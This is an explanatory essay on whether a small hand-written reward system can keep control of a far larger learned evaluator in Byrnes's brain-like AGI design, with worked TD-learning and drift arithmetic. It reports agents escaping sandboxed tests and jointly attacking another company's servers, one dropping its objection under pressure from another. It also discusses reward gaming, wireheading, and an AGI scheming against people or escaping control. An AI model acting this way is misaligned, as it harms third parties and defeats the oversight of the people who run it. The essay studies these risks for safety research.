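# Whether a small hand-designed steering subsystem can keep control of a much larger learned evaluator

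## The steering subsystem, the learned evaluator and what control means

Brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical form of AI that would learn, plan and acquire goals roughly as the human brain does. One detailed proposal divides the system into a small part and a large part. People write the small part, which then stays fixed and computes rewards and other training signals. The large part begins with no useful knowledge, learns to predict those signals, and uses its predictions to choose plans. It is an open question whether the small part keeps control as the large part grows.

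The proposal comes from Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, who based it on a theory of the brain. Byrnes calls the small part the steering subsystem and identifies it, in people, mainly with the hypothalamus and brainstem. He assigns nearly everything else in the brain to the learned system. Adam Marblestone has argued since 2016 that the brain trains itself with many built-in cost functions. In *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, published in Asterisk, he explains Byrnes's theory to non-specialists and concedes that most of its details have yet to be validated. The AI design could work even if the theory is wrong about the brain, but we could then learn much less about the design from studying animals and people.

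Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 2* describes the design as a not-yet-invented kind of "actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning". A reinforcement learning system uses rewards to learn how to behave. It is "model-based" if it plans with a learned model of the world, and "actor-critic" if one component proposes actions and another scores them. Byrnes thinks such a system would have more in common with MuZero, a game-playing program that plans with a learned model, than with today's language models. If language models turn out to be enough for general intelligence, the design may have little bearing on how AI develops.

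### Learning from scratch

*“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (Byrnes, revised 2026) defines a component as learning from scratch if its first outputs help the organism no more often than chance and become useful only through learning within a lifetime. A neural network with random starting weights fits this definition, and so does an empty flash drive. The definition allows for plenty of innate structure. On this account, the genome supplies the rule for changing connections, the large-scale wiring, and settings such as how fast each region learns, but not the content that the component learns.

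Byrnes hypothesizes that the cortex, the cerebellum and the striatum (a structure beneath the cortex) learn from scratch, while the hypothalamus and brainstem do not. If so, anything useful a newborn does without having learned it must come from the steering subsystem. Some developmental researchers do hold that the cortex does not control eye, face, head or limb movements at birth. But Byrnes is rightly wary of this evidence. Psychologists have argued for decades over whether newborns really imitate an adult who sticks out a tongue, and even a three-month-old has had about 4 million waking seconds to learn.

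"Fixed" also needs a qualification, because the hypothalamus and brainstem change with experience. One circuit in the mouse hypothalamus strengthens as the animal wins fights, which makes it more aggressive. Byrnes treats this circuit as a kind of counter with perhaps one adjustable number, whereas a system that learns from scratch may have millions or more. So the steering subsystem has a few adjustable settings, but it does not build up a model of the world.

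### One bite of cake

Suppose someone is about to taste a particular cake for the first time. The learned system already contains a world model, built mostly by predicting sensory input, which stores patterns such as what cakes look like, how forks work and what "me eating this cake" would involve. The planner uses this model to propose thoughts and plans, in this case "lift the fork". The learned evaluator then scores the plan by predicting, from the pattern of activity in the world model, what the steering subsystem will shortly signal. Having no experience of this cake, it predicts a mildly pleasant signal.

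When the cake reaches the tongue, one branch of the taste signal runs to the cortex, where it becomes more input for the world model. The other runs to the medulla, part of the brainstem, where innate circuits combine taste and texture with the state of the body and trigger salivation, hormone release and a strong positive reward. These circuits can do this without a concept of cake. The steering subsystem has cruder senses of its own. For vision, it uses the superior colliculus, a brainstem structure that detects motion, faces and threats by largely innate rules.

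The reward exceeds the prediction, so a correction signal changes the evaluator's connections until "me eating this cake" scores higher. Two years later, an idle memory of the cake gets a slightly positive score, a plan to phone the bakery scores better, and a fork on its way to the mouth scores best. The planner keeps high-scoring thoughts and drops low-scoring ones, so it tends to move from remembering the cake to phoning the bakery to eating. An innate response to sugar has become a goal that involves bakeries and telephones, although the steering subsystem has no representation of either.

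Byrnes's fuller version has many evaluators, perhaps hundreds or thousands, which he calls Thought Assessors. Each learns to predict a different innate signal, such as salivation or goosebumps. One predicts valence, the overall goodness or badness of a thought, and AI researchers would call it the value function or critic. The steering subsystem combines all these predictions with its own sensory inputs and sets the final valence. Most of the time it uses the predicted valence unchanged, but it overrides the prediction when its own circuits have contrary evidence. For example, a nauseous person who phones the bakery to order a cake for next week may feel some disgust, because the steering subsystem receives a prediction of eating while it senses an unsettled stomach.

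### Reward, value and prediction error

Three quantities describe this loop. Reward, written r, is the innate signal at one moment. Value, written V, is the evaluator's estimate of the reward still to come from a given situation or thought. Prediction error is the gap between that estimate and a slightly later, better-informed one. Temporal-difference learning, a standard method in the field and in its main textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), computes the error at each step:

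error = r + γV(next) − V(now)

The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less. V(now) then moves by a fraction of the error, and that fraction is the learning rate.

In this example, γ = 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.25. The fork is near the mouth and V(now) = 2. The bite brings r = 10 and no further reward is expected, so V(next) = 0. The error is 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 2 = 8, and the value of the approaching fork rises by a quarter of that, from 2 to 4. Next time, the person phones the bakery first. Phoning starts with a value of 0, brings no reward itself and, if we ignore the wait, leads directly to the approaching fork. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 4 − 0 = 3.6, so the value of phoning rises from 0 to 0.9.

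The bite caused a grounded update, meaning one driven by an innate signal. The phone call caused an update by bootstrapping, in which the evaluator moves one of its predictions towards another. Bootstrapping lets value spread back to plans made days ahead, and it also means that the evaluator gets much of its training from its own output.

The brain may not use exactly this rule. Byrnes (revised 2024), in *The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning*, favours something closer to a switch than a sum. When the steering subsystem overrides, the evaluator trains on the innate signal; otherwise it trains on its own next output. Value then approximates the next innate signal, however long that takes to arrive, rather than a running total. One of Byrnes's reasons is that a stubbed toe that hurts for 40 seconds does not seem twice as bad as one that hurts for 20. He doubts that the choice matters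 much overall, but it does affect control. In the textbook rule, a reward of zero still gives the evaluator information. With a switch, the evaluator receives no ground truth between overrides, and while its inputs stay the same its error is exactly zero, whether or not its prediction is accurate.

There is good evidence that the brain computes an error of this kind. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a survey of what neuroscience could offer AI safety, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) count the error's link to dopamine among the most celebrated results of computational neuroscience. Dopamine neurons change their firing when a reward comes unexpectedly or an expected one fails to come. Reward in the brain is more complicated than the single r in the formula. It has many components (food, water, sleep, affection), changes over a lifetime, and depends on bodily need, so water is highly rewarding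 to a thirsty person only until the thirst has gone. Mineault and colleagues also consider it an open question how learned rewards such as money develop from innate ones. PVLV, a simulation of the reward circuits, handles this with separate systems for primary and learned value.

### How lopsided the brain is

Byrnes puts more than 90% of human brain volume in the learned system, with about 80% in the cortex and striatum and about 10% in the cerebellum. He compares species by their telencephalon, the front division of the brain, which mostly overlaps with the cortex and striatum. He puts it at 87% of the brain in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 77% in certain parrots, 51% in chickens, 45% in crocodiles and 22% in frogs. *A high-resolution in vivo magnetic resonance imaging atlas* reports an average volume of 0.83 cubic centimetres for the human hypothalamus, which is less than a thousandth of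 the brain.

Brain volume is a loose guide to the number of neurons. Parrots and songbirds have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass, according to *Different ways of evolving tool-using brains in teleosts and amniotes*. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, everything outside the cortex and cerebellum weighs 565 grams in the elephant and 118 grams in the human, yet holds about 0.7 billion neurons in both. Counting neurons instead of volume makes the imbalance in the human brain more extreme and shifts it toward the cerebellum. *The uniqueness of the human brain* gives a total of 86 billion neurons, of which 16 billion are in the cortex. Combined with the 0.7 billion figure, this leaves nearly 70 billion for the cerebellum and under 1% for the rest of the brain, which includes the striatum as well as the steering subsystem.

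The steering subsystem is small, but its cell types suggest that it is not simple. Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023), in *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, sorted 4.4 million cell nuclei by gene activity into about 5,000 clusters. The midbrain had the greatest diversity of types, followed by the hypothalamus, the pons and the medulla. Byrnes assigns all of these regions to steering. Marblestone, in the Asterisk essay, takes this as a sign that much of evolution's bespoke design is there. That seems fair, but the types are not equally distinct. In a second mouse atlas, *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, Yao and colleagues (2023) found that the lower parts of the brain have more neuron types, but that these resemble one another more closely than the types higher up. We can't tell how much influence the steering subsystem has from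 any count of its tissue or cells.

### What people would write in an AI version

An AI version would have some reward code and a vastly larger number of learned parameters. People would write the reward code and the rules for any other training signals. They would also choose the learning algorithm, the architecture and the settings, much as the genome does for the cortex. Training would produce the world model, the evaluator's predictions and the plans.

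This limits what the reward code can say. Byrnes gives the example of a programmer who wants an AI to try to cure Alzheimer's disease. The concept of a cure lies somewhere inside a huge learned structure that nobody can easily read, so the programmer has no straightforward way to write code that refers to it. It is much easier to reward something the code can measure directly, such as the balance of a bank account. (No animal has an innate drive of that kind, but nothing obliges programmers to stick to the drives that evolution produced.)

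### Three conditions for control

Even if a small steering subsystem can train a much larger learned evaluator, the evaluator may not stay under its control. Control means that the steering subsystem's rules continue to shape what the whole system pursues, as intended. This definition is too vague to test, but it can be broken down into three conditions that an experimenter could check.

- The evaluator's predictions stay tied to the innate signals. The test is to compare its scores with the signals that actually follow. If the bakery changes its recipe and the cake turns bitter, the score for eating it should fall within a few bites. The risk to this condition is predictor drift, a growing error in the evaluator relative to the signals it learned to predict.
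- The innate signals still change behaviour, and in the intended direction. The test is to turn a reward up or down and watch what the system does. This condition can fail through gaming, which means earning the signal in a way the designer did not intend. Diet soda is a mild human case, since it delivers sweetness without the calories. (Evolution intends nothing, so for brains "intended" has to mean the function that the signal evolved to serve.) It can also fail through ignoring, which means acting on learned values in spite of contrary innate signals, as a hunger striker does.
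- The inputs to the steering subsystem still report the world. The test is to check what reaches it against an independent measurement of the same thing. The risk is input influence, where the learned system changes what the steering subsystem receives, either from inside or by rearranging the world. Wireheading goes further: the system seizes or stimulates the reward signal itself instead of doing what the signal was meant to reward.

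The condition on inputs must allow the learned system some influence, because the design depends on it. The evaluator's predictions are inputs to the steering subsystem. For example, a person can salivate just by imagining a very salty cracker. The condition should require that enough information still arrive by other routes to correct a false prediction.

An experimenter would need all three tests, because a system can pass one and fail another. For example, an agent that has taken over its own reward signal can predict that signal perfectly, so checking only prediction error would not reveal the problem.

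## The argument that a small fixed teacher can train a large learner

The argument for control is that the steering subsystem has less to do than the learned system. It only has to recognise a few kinds of outcome after they happen, and the learned system does the rest, including making and understanding plans. If that is enough, the learned system can grow very large while the steering subsystem stays the same size. Byrnes, Marblestone and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador have each set out versions of this argument. Byrnes's version is the most detailed, but he does not find it very reassuring.

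### Scoring after the fact

In the cake example, the brainstem only had to detect sugar, and the evaluator learned that phoning a bakery was a good idea. A cleverer planner might make much longer plans to get cake, such as moving to a town with better bakeries, and the same sugar detector would still be enough.

A short piece of code can recognise checkmate, and the result of a chess game (win, draw or loss) carries at most 1.6 bits of information. MuZero still learned from such results to play better than any person. Byrnes points out that one learning algorithm can master either chess or Go, depending on the reward and sensory data it receives. In Asterisk, Marblestone similarly argues that squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to deceive each other because their steering subsystems reward different things, although their learned systems have much the same structure.

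But chess makes the argument look stronger than it is, because the programmer only wants the program to win, and the rules of the game define winning completely. Nobody has a rule that defines running a company honestly that completely.

Scoring after the fact is also no use if the first mistake is fatal. Mice apparently have a brainstem circuit that, without any learning, detects an expanding dark shape overhead, often a diving bird, and makes the mouse run. Byrnes thinks the steering subsystem handles many such jobs by itself, and trains the learned system only where an animal can survive getting things wrong for a while.

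Survival and reproduction would make poor rewards because, as Marblestone says, an animal that had to learn from them would be dead or would have failed to mate before it could learn. Evolved reward systems instead respond to things that tend to come earlier, such as food, warmth, play and exploration. These rewards make learning within one lifetime possible, but each is only a stand-in for what it evolved to serve, so an animal can get the reward without serving that purpose.

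### Fixed categories, learned scores

The steering subsystem works with a list of responses that is fixed for life, including salivating, laughing, crying, getting goosebumps and running away. But the situations that trigger each response change enormously.

Marblestone gives the example of the shame he would feel if he made a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. On Byrnes's theory, much of that shame comes from a negative signal in the steering subsystem. Yet nothing in the hypothalamus or brainstem represents "scientist" or "admire". The genome could not have specified which neurons would represent these concepts, or even that a given child would learn them. Marblestone calls this a version of the symbol grounding problem, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's term for the problem of how symbols connect to the things they stand for.

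Byrnes's answer is the Thought Assessor, which learns to predict an innate signal using inputs from many neurons in the learned system. Inputs that don't help with the prediction lose their influence. If activity in the neurons for "someone I admire just saw me get it wrong" reliably comes before the innate response, the assessor learns to predict the response from that activity. The steering subsystem doesn't need to understand the concept, because it receives a prediction about one of its own signals, which its fixed rules can use.

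Laughter is one of the best-developed examples. Byrnes proposes that circuits in the hypothalamus trigger laughter when they detect mild signs of danger and no other evidence of serious trouble. Tickling and peekaboo meet these conditions in a baby. An adult also laughs at jokes, or from nerves, because the assessor has learned to recognize much more abstract mixtures of threat and safety. Researchers have found circuits of this kind in rats by tickling them.

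Some evidence suggests that crude innate cues can teach rich concepts. Marblestone cites a 2012 computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, which starts with a detector for one object setting another in motion. Whatever does the moving is likely to be a hand, so the detector can label hands for a learning system. If the system also has an innate face detector, it can work out where people are looking, based on the assumption that eyes tend to turn towards hands. Fruit flies provide some anatomical support for having many separate training signals. They have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, and each kind projects to its own compartments of the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning associations.

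Songbirds are the most interesting case because their reward depends on something they have learned. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note comes closer to the remembered song or further from it. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals. Marblestone interprets this to mean that the bird first learns an evaluator for matching its tutor and then uses it to train its own singing. That supports the idea that a simple instinct can make use of learned content. It also means that the instinct to copy does not determine which song the bird learns, since that depends on what it hears.

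None of this shows that Thought Assessors exist. Marblestone thinks testing the theory properly would take very large brain-mapping projects, and probably more than a few years even with them.

If the theory is right, the learned system cannot add a new response to the steering subsystem's list, but it can attach an existing one to almost anything. This matters a great deal for whom people feel sympathy for, which Byrnes (2026) discusses in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. He thinks people have innate detectors for other people, based on cues such as faces, gaits, speech sounds and soft touch. These reliably lead to sympathy for family members and not for bacteria, but the result varies between those extremes. Someone may regard bees as little machines, then read a blog post or notice that their friends care about bees, and start caring too. An AI with the same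 detectors might end up indifferent to people, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

### Separate senses

Byrnes argues that the steering subsystem needs its own senses because its fixed rules need fixed inputs. Suppose the mouse's escape circuit instead took its input from the visual cortex. The visual cortex learns from scratch, so it may or may not come to represent expanding dark shapes, and the genome could not specify in advance which neurons would do so.

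The neuroscientist David Linden has cited the brain's duplicate sensory systems as an example of its clumsy design. Byrnes disagrees, and says he would put two sensory systems into an AGI. He finds the same arrangement in fruit flies, where smells go both to the mushroom body, which learns, and to the lateral horn, which he takes to be the innate route.

The main benefit for control is that the steering subsystem has an independent check on the learned system's predictions. The taste of a bitter cake reaches the brainstem whatever the cortex predicted. But the check covers only what the fixed senses can detect, which does not include whether a scientific argument is sound or whether a business partner has lied. The steering subsystem has to rely on the learned system's predictions for such questions, which are the kind on which people would most like to supervise an advanced AI.

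AI designers can train a detector in advance, freeze it and build it into the steering subsystem, which evolution could not do. Byrnes thinks a detector for human speech would be trivial to make with today's tools. A frozen detector could recognise much subtler things than the superior colliculus can, but it would not improve as the learned system exposed it to new situations.

### Zador on knowing and caring

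Zador, a professor of biology at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, is the most direct advocate of the claim that a small system can control a large one. In *What AI can learn from hunger* (The Transmitter, 2026), he argues that a small set of wants keeps durable control over a much larger cognitive system in biological brains, and that AI safety should learn from this.

He begins with an incident from July 2026. About 1,200 AI agents at OpenAI were taking a cybersecurity test, each supposedly in its own sealed environment. They broke out and began communicating, and roughly 700 joined an attack lasting several days on the servers of another company, Hugging Face. One agent wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm," but dropped its objection and carried on when a second agent pressed it to continue. A few others quit, and hardly any tried to warn a person.

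Zador concludes that the agents knew they were breaking the rules but did not care. He defines a system as knowing that an action is harmful if it represents that fact internally, and as caring if the fact changes what it does. Developers train language models mostly on huge amounts of text, then add a final round of training that rewards helpful and harmless behaviour. The essay describes the result of that final round as a veneer that people can easily strip away.

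This distinction helps because testing what a system knows reveals little about what it will do. It is also close to one of the conditions for control, that innate signals must still change behaviour. But by Zador's definition, the agents that walked away did care. The one that objected may have cared a little, but not enough to withstand encouragement from another agent. So the durability of a want matters at least as much as its presence, which fits Zador's thesis.

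The incident is good evidence of a weakness in how developers now train language models, but much weaker evidence about whether a brain-like design would do better. Evidence on that question has to come from brains, and experiments on hunger neurons in mice test the claim more directly than any argument can.

Hunger is also a favourable example because the body can measure its own energy supply, and because a meal satisfies hunger for only a few hours, so the signal keeps coming back whatever the animal has learned. It is unclear what signal could play the same role for a want such as "do not damage other people's servers". Somebody would need to write a fixed rule that detects the damage, and keep it working against a system that might be very good at hiding that damage.

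### An information budget

Some rough arithmetic shows how much a small teacher can and can't do. The figures are an illustration, not a measurement.

Suppose the steering subsystem sends 10 bits of training signal a second, for 16 waking hours a day, over 20 years. That comes to about 4 billion bits. The human brain has something like 100 trillion synapses, so each bit would have to determine the strength of about 24,000 of them. The rate of 10 bits a second is arbitrary, but even 1,000 separate signals at that rate would provide only one bit for every 24 synapses. The genome also holds too little information to set each synapse. It has about 3 billion letters at 2 bits each, or 6 billion bits, and some of those are needed to build the rest of the body.

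So the steering subsystem cannot specify the learned system. Most of the information must come from elsewhere, probably the senses. At 10 million bits a second, the senses would supply around 40 bits per synapse over the same 20 years, which is plenty for building a world model.

A proponent can reply that the steering subsystem does not need to specify the learned system. Once a world model exists, the subsystem only has to mark some of the model's patterns as good or bad. Picking one pattern out of a billion takes about 30 bits, or three seconds of signal at the assumed rate, so on this view 4 billion bits is more than the subsystem needs.

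I think this reply is right about the quantity of information but leaves out a problem with its content.

Suppose a child eats cake only at birthday parties, and Grandma always brings it. "Sweet food", "birthday parties" and "things Grandma brings" then predict the reward equally well, and more parties like these would not separate them. One slice eaten alone at home would help a great deal. Until then, the child's evaluator has to generalise to score new situations, and the scores depend on the learning algorithm and on what else is in the world model.

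More varied experience can settle cases like this one, but only if good and bad conduct earn different rewards. A bank balance, for example, rises by the same amount whether the money was earned or stolen. Other situations never come up in training because the AI is not yet capable enough to bring them about. In all of these cases, the AI's behaviour depends mostly on how it generalises, which the people who write the reward code influence only indirectly.

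### Hawkins and the cortex on its own

Jeff Hawkins, an engineer and brain theorist whose writings influenced Byrnes, divides the brain in nearly the same way as Byrnes does. In *A Thousand Brains*, he argues against the idea that AGI poses a catastrophic risk. A central claim is that a cortex alone has no dangerous goals, because a model of the world does not by itself include any goals.

Byrnes largely accepts the claim about the cortex, but replies that nobody plans to build a cortex alone. A world model without a reward would have no basis for choosing one plan over another, so developers who want an AGI to do things will attach a steering subsystem. Safety therefore has to be judged for the two parts together, and it depends on what the steering subsystem rewards. This reply seems decisive against the argument as Byrnes presents it, though he admits that his paraphrase of Hawkins may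 be a bit unkind.

Byrnes and Hawkins also disagree about where good motives come from. Byrnes suspects that Hawkins attributes noble aims, such as understanding the universe, to the cortex, and hunger and the sex drive to the older parts of the brain. Byrnes thinks all motivation ultimately comes from the steering subsystem. He points out that if the cortex has no goals, it cannot be the part of us that hopes for a better future.

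Hawkins's argument is in tension with Zador's, because Hawkins is reassured by a learned system having no drives, while Zador wants AI developers to learn from animals' drives. Byrnes thinks an AGI that acts will inevitably have some drives, so the choice is between good ones and bad ones.

### No known reward code

Byrnes accepts the architecture but expects it to go badly. He says the choice of reward function is by far the most important point at which people can intervene in a brain-like AGI. But he says nobody currently knows how to write any innate drive that would definitely keep such a system under control.

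Part of Byrnes's reason is that competence may need far fewer drives than good conduct does. A curiosity drive, and perhaps a drive to pay attention to human language, might be enough to get a learned system to general intelligence. As evidence that competence doesn't require good conduct, he offers high-functioning sociopaths. They can make elaborate plans and correctly answer questions about ethics, but the answers do not motivate them; in Zador's terms, they know but do not care. So a small teacher could train a capable learner without making it kind.

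The developers also have to learn from hindsight. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), an annual review, Byrnes expects them to try an obvious reward function, switch the AI off if it misbehaves, fix the problem and try again. He expects this to work while the AI is weak and to fail catastrophically once it is strong enough to escape control. To avoid this, he writes, developers could try to give the AGI particular desires directly or base its reward function on human social instincts. He says that both kinds of plan have "severe issues" and may not be solvable.

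*My AGI safety research*, his latest review, published on 4 December 2026, repeats the previous year's account of the threat with only minor updates. He still thinks that human intelligence comes mainly from one large learning algorithm centred on the cortex, which is different from language models and more powerful. In the 2025 version, he also wrote that developers who reproduce this algorithm should expect an AGI that schemes against people, unless someone invents new techniques to prevent it.

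One strong point in favour of the plan based on social instincts is that at least a few people turn out wise and kind, so a human steering subsystem can produce good adults some of the time. However, those people think at human speed and live among others of roughly equal power. Byrnes's biggest concern about the plan in 2025 was that the instincts may work only under those conditions.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes considers two innate rewards. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy, and Approval Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend approves of you. A powerful AGI with only Sympathy Reward might put everyone on a heroin drip. Approval Reward should push against this, because in people it leads to pride, honesty and respect for other people's wishes. Byrnes tentatively favours an AGI that takes pride in finding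 out the truth. People could then ask it to work out what to do next.

Byrnes is unsure whether Approval Reward would survive a large difference in power. When he feels tempted to lie, he says, he pictures getting caught and feeling ashamed. This picture might not deter a superintelligent AI that could make plans for which getting caught was hardly conceivable. But he also says that people can act well out of pride, or to live up to the standards of a fictional character who will never find out, and that an AGI might need less real approval than people do. If honesty does depend on an occasional real experience of shame, though, an AI that nobody can catch would stop receiving the innate signal that taught it to be honest.

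## The mathematics of predictor drift

If the innate signal that taught an evaluator something stops arriving, the evaluator may keep what it learned, gradually lose it, or diverge to an absurd value. The outcome depends on how the evaluator learns between innate signals. Simple algebra shows what makes the difference only in toy models. It can show that a kind of drift is possible and what makes it worse, but not how large the drift is in a brain or in an AI that nobody has built.

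### Override and deferral

Byrnes's predictor trains on an innate signal in override mode and on its own next output in "defer-to-predictor mode". Fixed circuitry switches between the two modes. The predictor forecasts a short time ahead, for example 0.3 seconds.

He illustrates this with digestive enzymes. The predictor usually determines how much enzyme the body makes. The steering subsystem overrides it if food arrives and there are too few enzymes, or if enzymes have been flowing for a long time and no food has come. The second override helps with control because it can correct a prediction even when nothing happens. With enough experience, the upward and downward corrections should balance, since any imbalance would keep changing the predictor.

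The predictor's output in context c is f(c), where c is everything the predictor receives from the rest of the learned system. During deferral, the error is f(c a moment later) − f(c now). In a constant context, this error is zero for any f, so a fear of 9 out of 10 is as stable as a fear of 1. Learning from a change of context is usually helpful. For example, someone who learns halfway to the bakery that it has closed should lower the value they assign to setting out.

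One override can correct a long stretch of deferral to the predictor. The thought "I'm getting lunch" is active on the bus to the restaurant and again at the first bite. Because the predictor gives the same output for the same input, a correction at the bite also changes its prediction on the bus next time. Without this shared thought, each repetition would move the correction only 0.3 seconds earlier, and Byrnes estimates that a person would need about 10 million holidays before they could plan one a month ahead.

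Byrnes thinks a story by the therapist David Burns may be a real case. As a schoolboy, Burns was afraid of heights, and a teacher had him stand at the top of a 12-foot ladder until the fear went away. He was terrified for roughly 15 minutes, then suddenly calm, and afterwards he loved climbing ladders. In Byrnes's interpretation, the predictor kept triggering fear because its context never changed, until the brainstem forced the body to calm down, which trained the predictor. The story fits the circuit well, but it is one anecdote, and other theories of how fear fades could explain it.

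Even an override may depend on other predictors. Someone alone in bed can laugh at a remembered joke, and on Byrnes's theory the laughter brings an innate reward. But the evidence that triggered this response came from other predictors, which were themselves in deferral. Counting overrides would therefore overstate how often the outside world corrects the evaluator.

### An exchange about feedback

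A commenter called TLW challenged the claim that the circuit settles down during deferral, and Byrnes agreed with the objection. If the predictor predicts 300 milliseconds ahead and trains on its own output, any output that repeats every 300 milliseconds matches its own target perfectly, so the error can be zero without the output being constant.

TLW then analysed the circuit in terms of feedback gain, which is how much a disturbance grows or shrinks on each trip around the loop. Disturbances die away if the gain is below 1 and grow into oscillations if it is above 1, like the squeal of a microphone too close to its loudspeaker. But a gain below 1 also makes the predictor underestimate every change, so TLW predicted that evolution would push the gain as close to 1 as is safe. TLW suggested that epileptic seizures might result when the gain rises above 1.

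Byrnes replied that this confuses the speed of the predictor's output with the speed of its learning. The output can jump at once when the context changes, even if the predictor's connections change over many seconds. In a static context, a predictor with slowly changing connections has nothing to make it oscillate. TLW answered that real neurons can fire rhythmically on a constant input, and that slow learning is also a problem because overrides may be rare. If the circuit spends one second a week in override mode, TLW wrote, it is learning about 0.002% of the time.

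The correct figure is about 0.00017%, since a week has 604,800 seconds. TLW's number would be about right for one second per waking day. The correction strengthens the objection, because a predictor with so little time to learn needs to change a lot each time.

To show that slow learning does no harm, Byrnes imagined dividing the learning rate by 1,000 and having a golf ball hit someone on 1,000 different days instead of one. The person should end up flinching just as fast. TLW objected that people don't get a thousand chances and often learn from a few examples or just one. Byrnes's better answer was that a single event can provide more training than it seems. Burns probably stayed on the ladder for at least 5 or 10 seconds after he calmed down, and the brain might replay the memory ten more times over the next day.

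Byrnes seems right about oscillation, since rare overrides do not necessarily make a predictor unstable. He also notes that epilepsy has many causes and can begin in areas that he doesn't think make this kind of prediction. TLW is right that the circuit accepts a family of wrong outputs during deferral, and that learning quickly from rare events strains it. Neither reported a simulation, and Byrnes says he has only run the algorithm in his head.

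For control, a constant wrong output is more worrying than an oscillating one because it produces no error until the next override. Engineers would soon notice an evaluator whose scores swung up and down three times a second.

### A runaway with no reward

When the context changes, bootstrapping can make an error grow. In a minimal example from Sutton and Barto's textbook, a situation with estimated value w leads to one with estimated value 2w, and there is no reward.

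In the cake example, suppose the smell of baking has strength 1 on the street and strength 2 at the bakery door. The evaluator multiplies the strength of the smell by one adjustable number, w, so the street scores w and the door scores 2w. But the bakery has stopped selling cake, so both should score 0.

With a discount factor of 0.99, the error on walking from the street to the door is

0 + 0.99 × 2w − w = 0.98w

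With a learning rate of 0.1, each walk adds 0.098w to w, which multiplies it by 1.098. If w starts at 10, it rises to 10.98, then to 12.06, and reaches about 1,070 after 50 walks. Each update is meant to bring the street's score closer to the door's, but both scores depend on w, so the door's score rises twice as fast and the gap widens. Josiah Hanna, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, uses the same numbers in his lecture slides.

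The growth happens whenever the discount factor is above 0.5, and a smaller learning rate only slows it. Byrnes's switch has no discount in its simplest form, so w would grow slightly faster, by a factor of 1.1. Values in a brain could not become infinite, since neurons have a maximum firing rate, but a score stuck at the maximum would still distort every choice.

The growth depends on the person never going inside. If they do, they find no cake, and the door's target becomes 0. The error is then −2w. The door's score changes by 2 for every change of 1 in w, so the update is 0.1 × 2 × (−2w) = −0.4w, which multiplies w by 0.6. If the person goes in on every visit, w is multiplied by 1.098 × 0.6, or about 0.66, per visit, and they soon lose interest in the street.

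If these grounded updates come at random and make up a fraction p of all updates, the average value of w shrinks only when

0.4p > 0.098(1 − p)

which gives p > 0.197, or about one grounded update in five. On a strictly regular schedule, one in six is just enough. It also matters where the correction lands. If the innate signal corrected the street's score instead of the door's, each correction would multiply w by only 0.9, and the evaluator would need about one in two.

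### The deadly triad

Sutton and Barto call the conditions behind this runaway the "deadly triad". They are function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy training. With function approximation, different situations share adjustable numbers, so changing one score changes others. In off-policy training, the evaluator learns from a different mix of situations than the behaviour it is evaluating would produce. The bakery example has all three conditions, where the evaluator learns repeatedly from the walk to the door but never from what comes next.

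Removing any one of these three conditions prevents the runaway. If the street and the door had separate numbers, and the door's stayed at 20, the street's score would settle at 19.8, which is still wrong. If the evaluator learned from actual rewards instead of the door's score, it would learn that none came. And if it learned from complete visits, the downward correction inside would cancel the upward correction made at the door.

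Richer models can have the same problem. A well-known counterexample by Leemon Baird has seven situations, eight adjustable numbers and no reward. Setting all eight numbers to zero would give exactly the correct values. Yet the numbers grow without limit under off-policy updates at any positive learning rate, although they converge under the on-policy mix. John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy found a case in which the values diverge even if the evaluator is set to the best available fit at every step. Such failures can occur in planning with a completely accurate model of the environment, so a better world model would not prevent them.

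A brain-like AGI would probably meet all three conditions. A large neural network shares its connections among many situations, and the design relies on bootstrapping. The planner can also imagine walking to the bakery far more often than the AGI walks there. The AGI would also have many evaluators learning about different outcomes from one stream of behaviour, which Sutton and Barto think requires off-policy learning.

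Byrnes's circuit may add another source of off-policy training. He thinks the brain sometimes sets the learning rate to zero when attention jumps, and he calls these gaps "power outages". If an alarm interrupts someone's maths homework, for example, the alarm is no evidence of whether taking a square root was a good idea, so it makes sense to skip the update. The gaps would be harmless if they happened at random, but if people tended to get distracted just before finding out that a plan had failed, they would skip the updates that keep w down.

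The triad makes divergence possible but not certain, so researchers have to measure how often it happens in trained agents. Sutton and Barto knew of no case in which Q-learning, a popular off-policy method, diverged when the agent mostly took the actions it rated best. They also describe evaluators that are always stable because they never extrapolate beyond the targets they have seen. Neural networks do extrapolate, and a general intelligence could hardly work without doing so. Bootstrapping is easier to reduce than extrapolation, and PVLV limits it by design, but learning without bootstrapping is often much slower.

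### Slow random drift

An evaluator can also wander away from the innate signals without any runaway. Suppose that at every step, random noise with standard deviation σ changes the error in one of its scores. With probability p, the step also includes a grounded update, which removes a fraction α of the existing error. The variance of the error then changes by the rule

new variance = [1 − pα(2 − α)] × old variance + σ²

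In the long run the two variances are equal, which gives

spread = σ / √(pα(2 − α))

where "spread" is the standard deviation of the error. The table uses σ = 0.01 and α = 0.1. Its last column supposes that a planner compares 100 equally good plans with independent, normally distributed errors and picks the one with the highest score.

| Chance of a grounded update per step | Spread of the error | Average overestimate of the chosen plan |
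|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.023 | 0.06 |
| 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.6 |
| 0.0001 | 2.3 | 5.8 |
| One a week, with one step a second | 18 | 45 |

For comparison, the first bite of cake earned a reward of 10. With one grounded update every 10,000 steps, the errors are large enough to affect many choices, and with one a week they are larger than the reward. The noise added at each step is only a thousandth of the reward, but it accumulates between updates.

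The noise is an assumption, and σ could be zero. In Byrnes's circuit, the noise would have to come from learning about other situations that use the same connections, from changing contexts, or, in a brain, from synaptic turnover. Without any of these, the evaluator would keep its value indefinitely, whether or not that value was correct.

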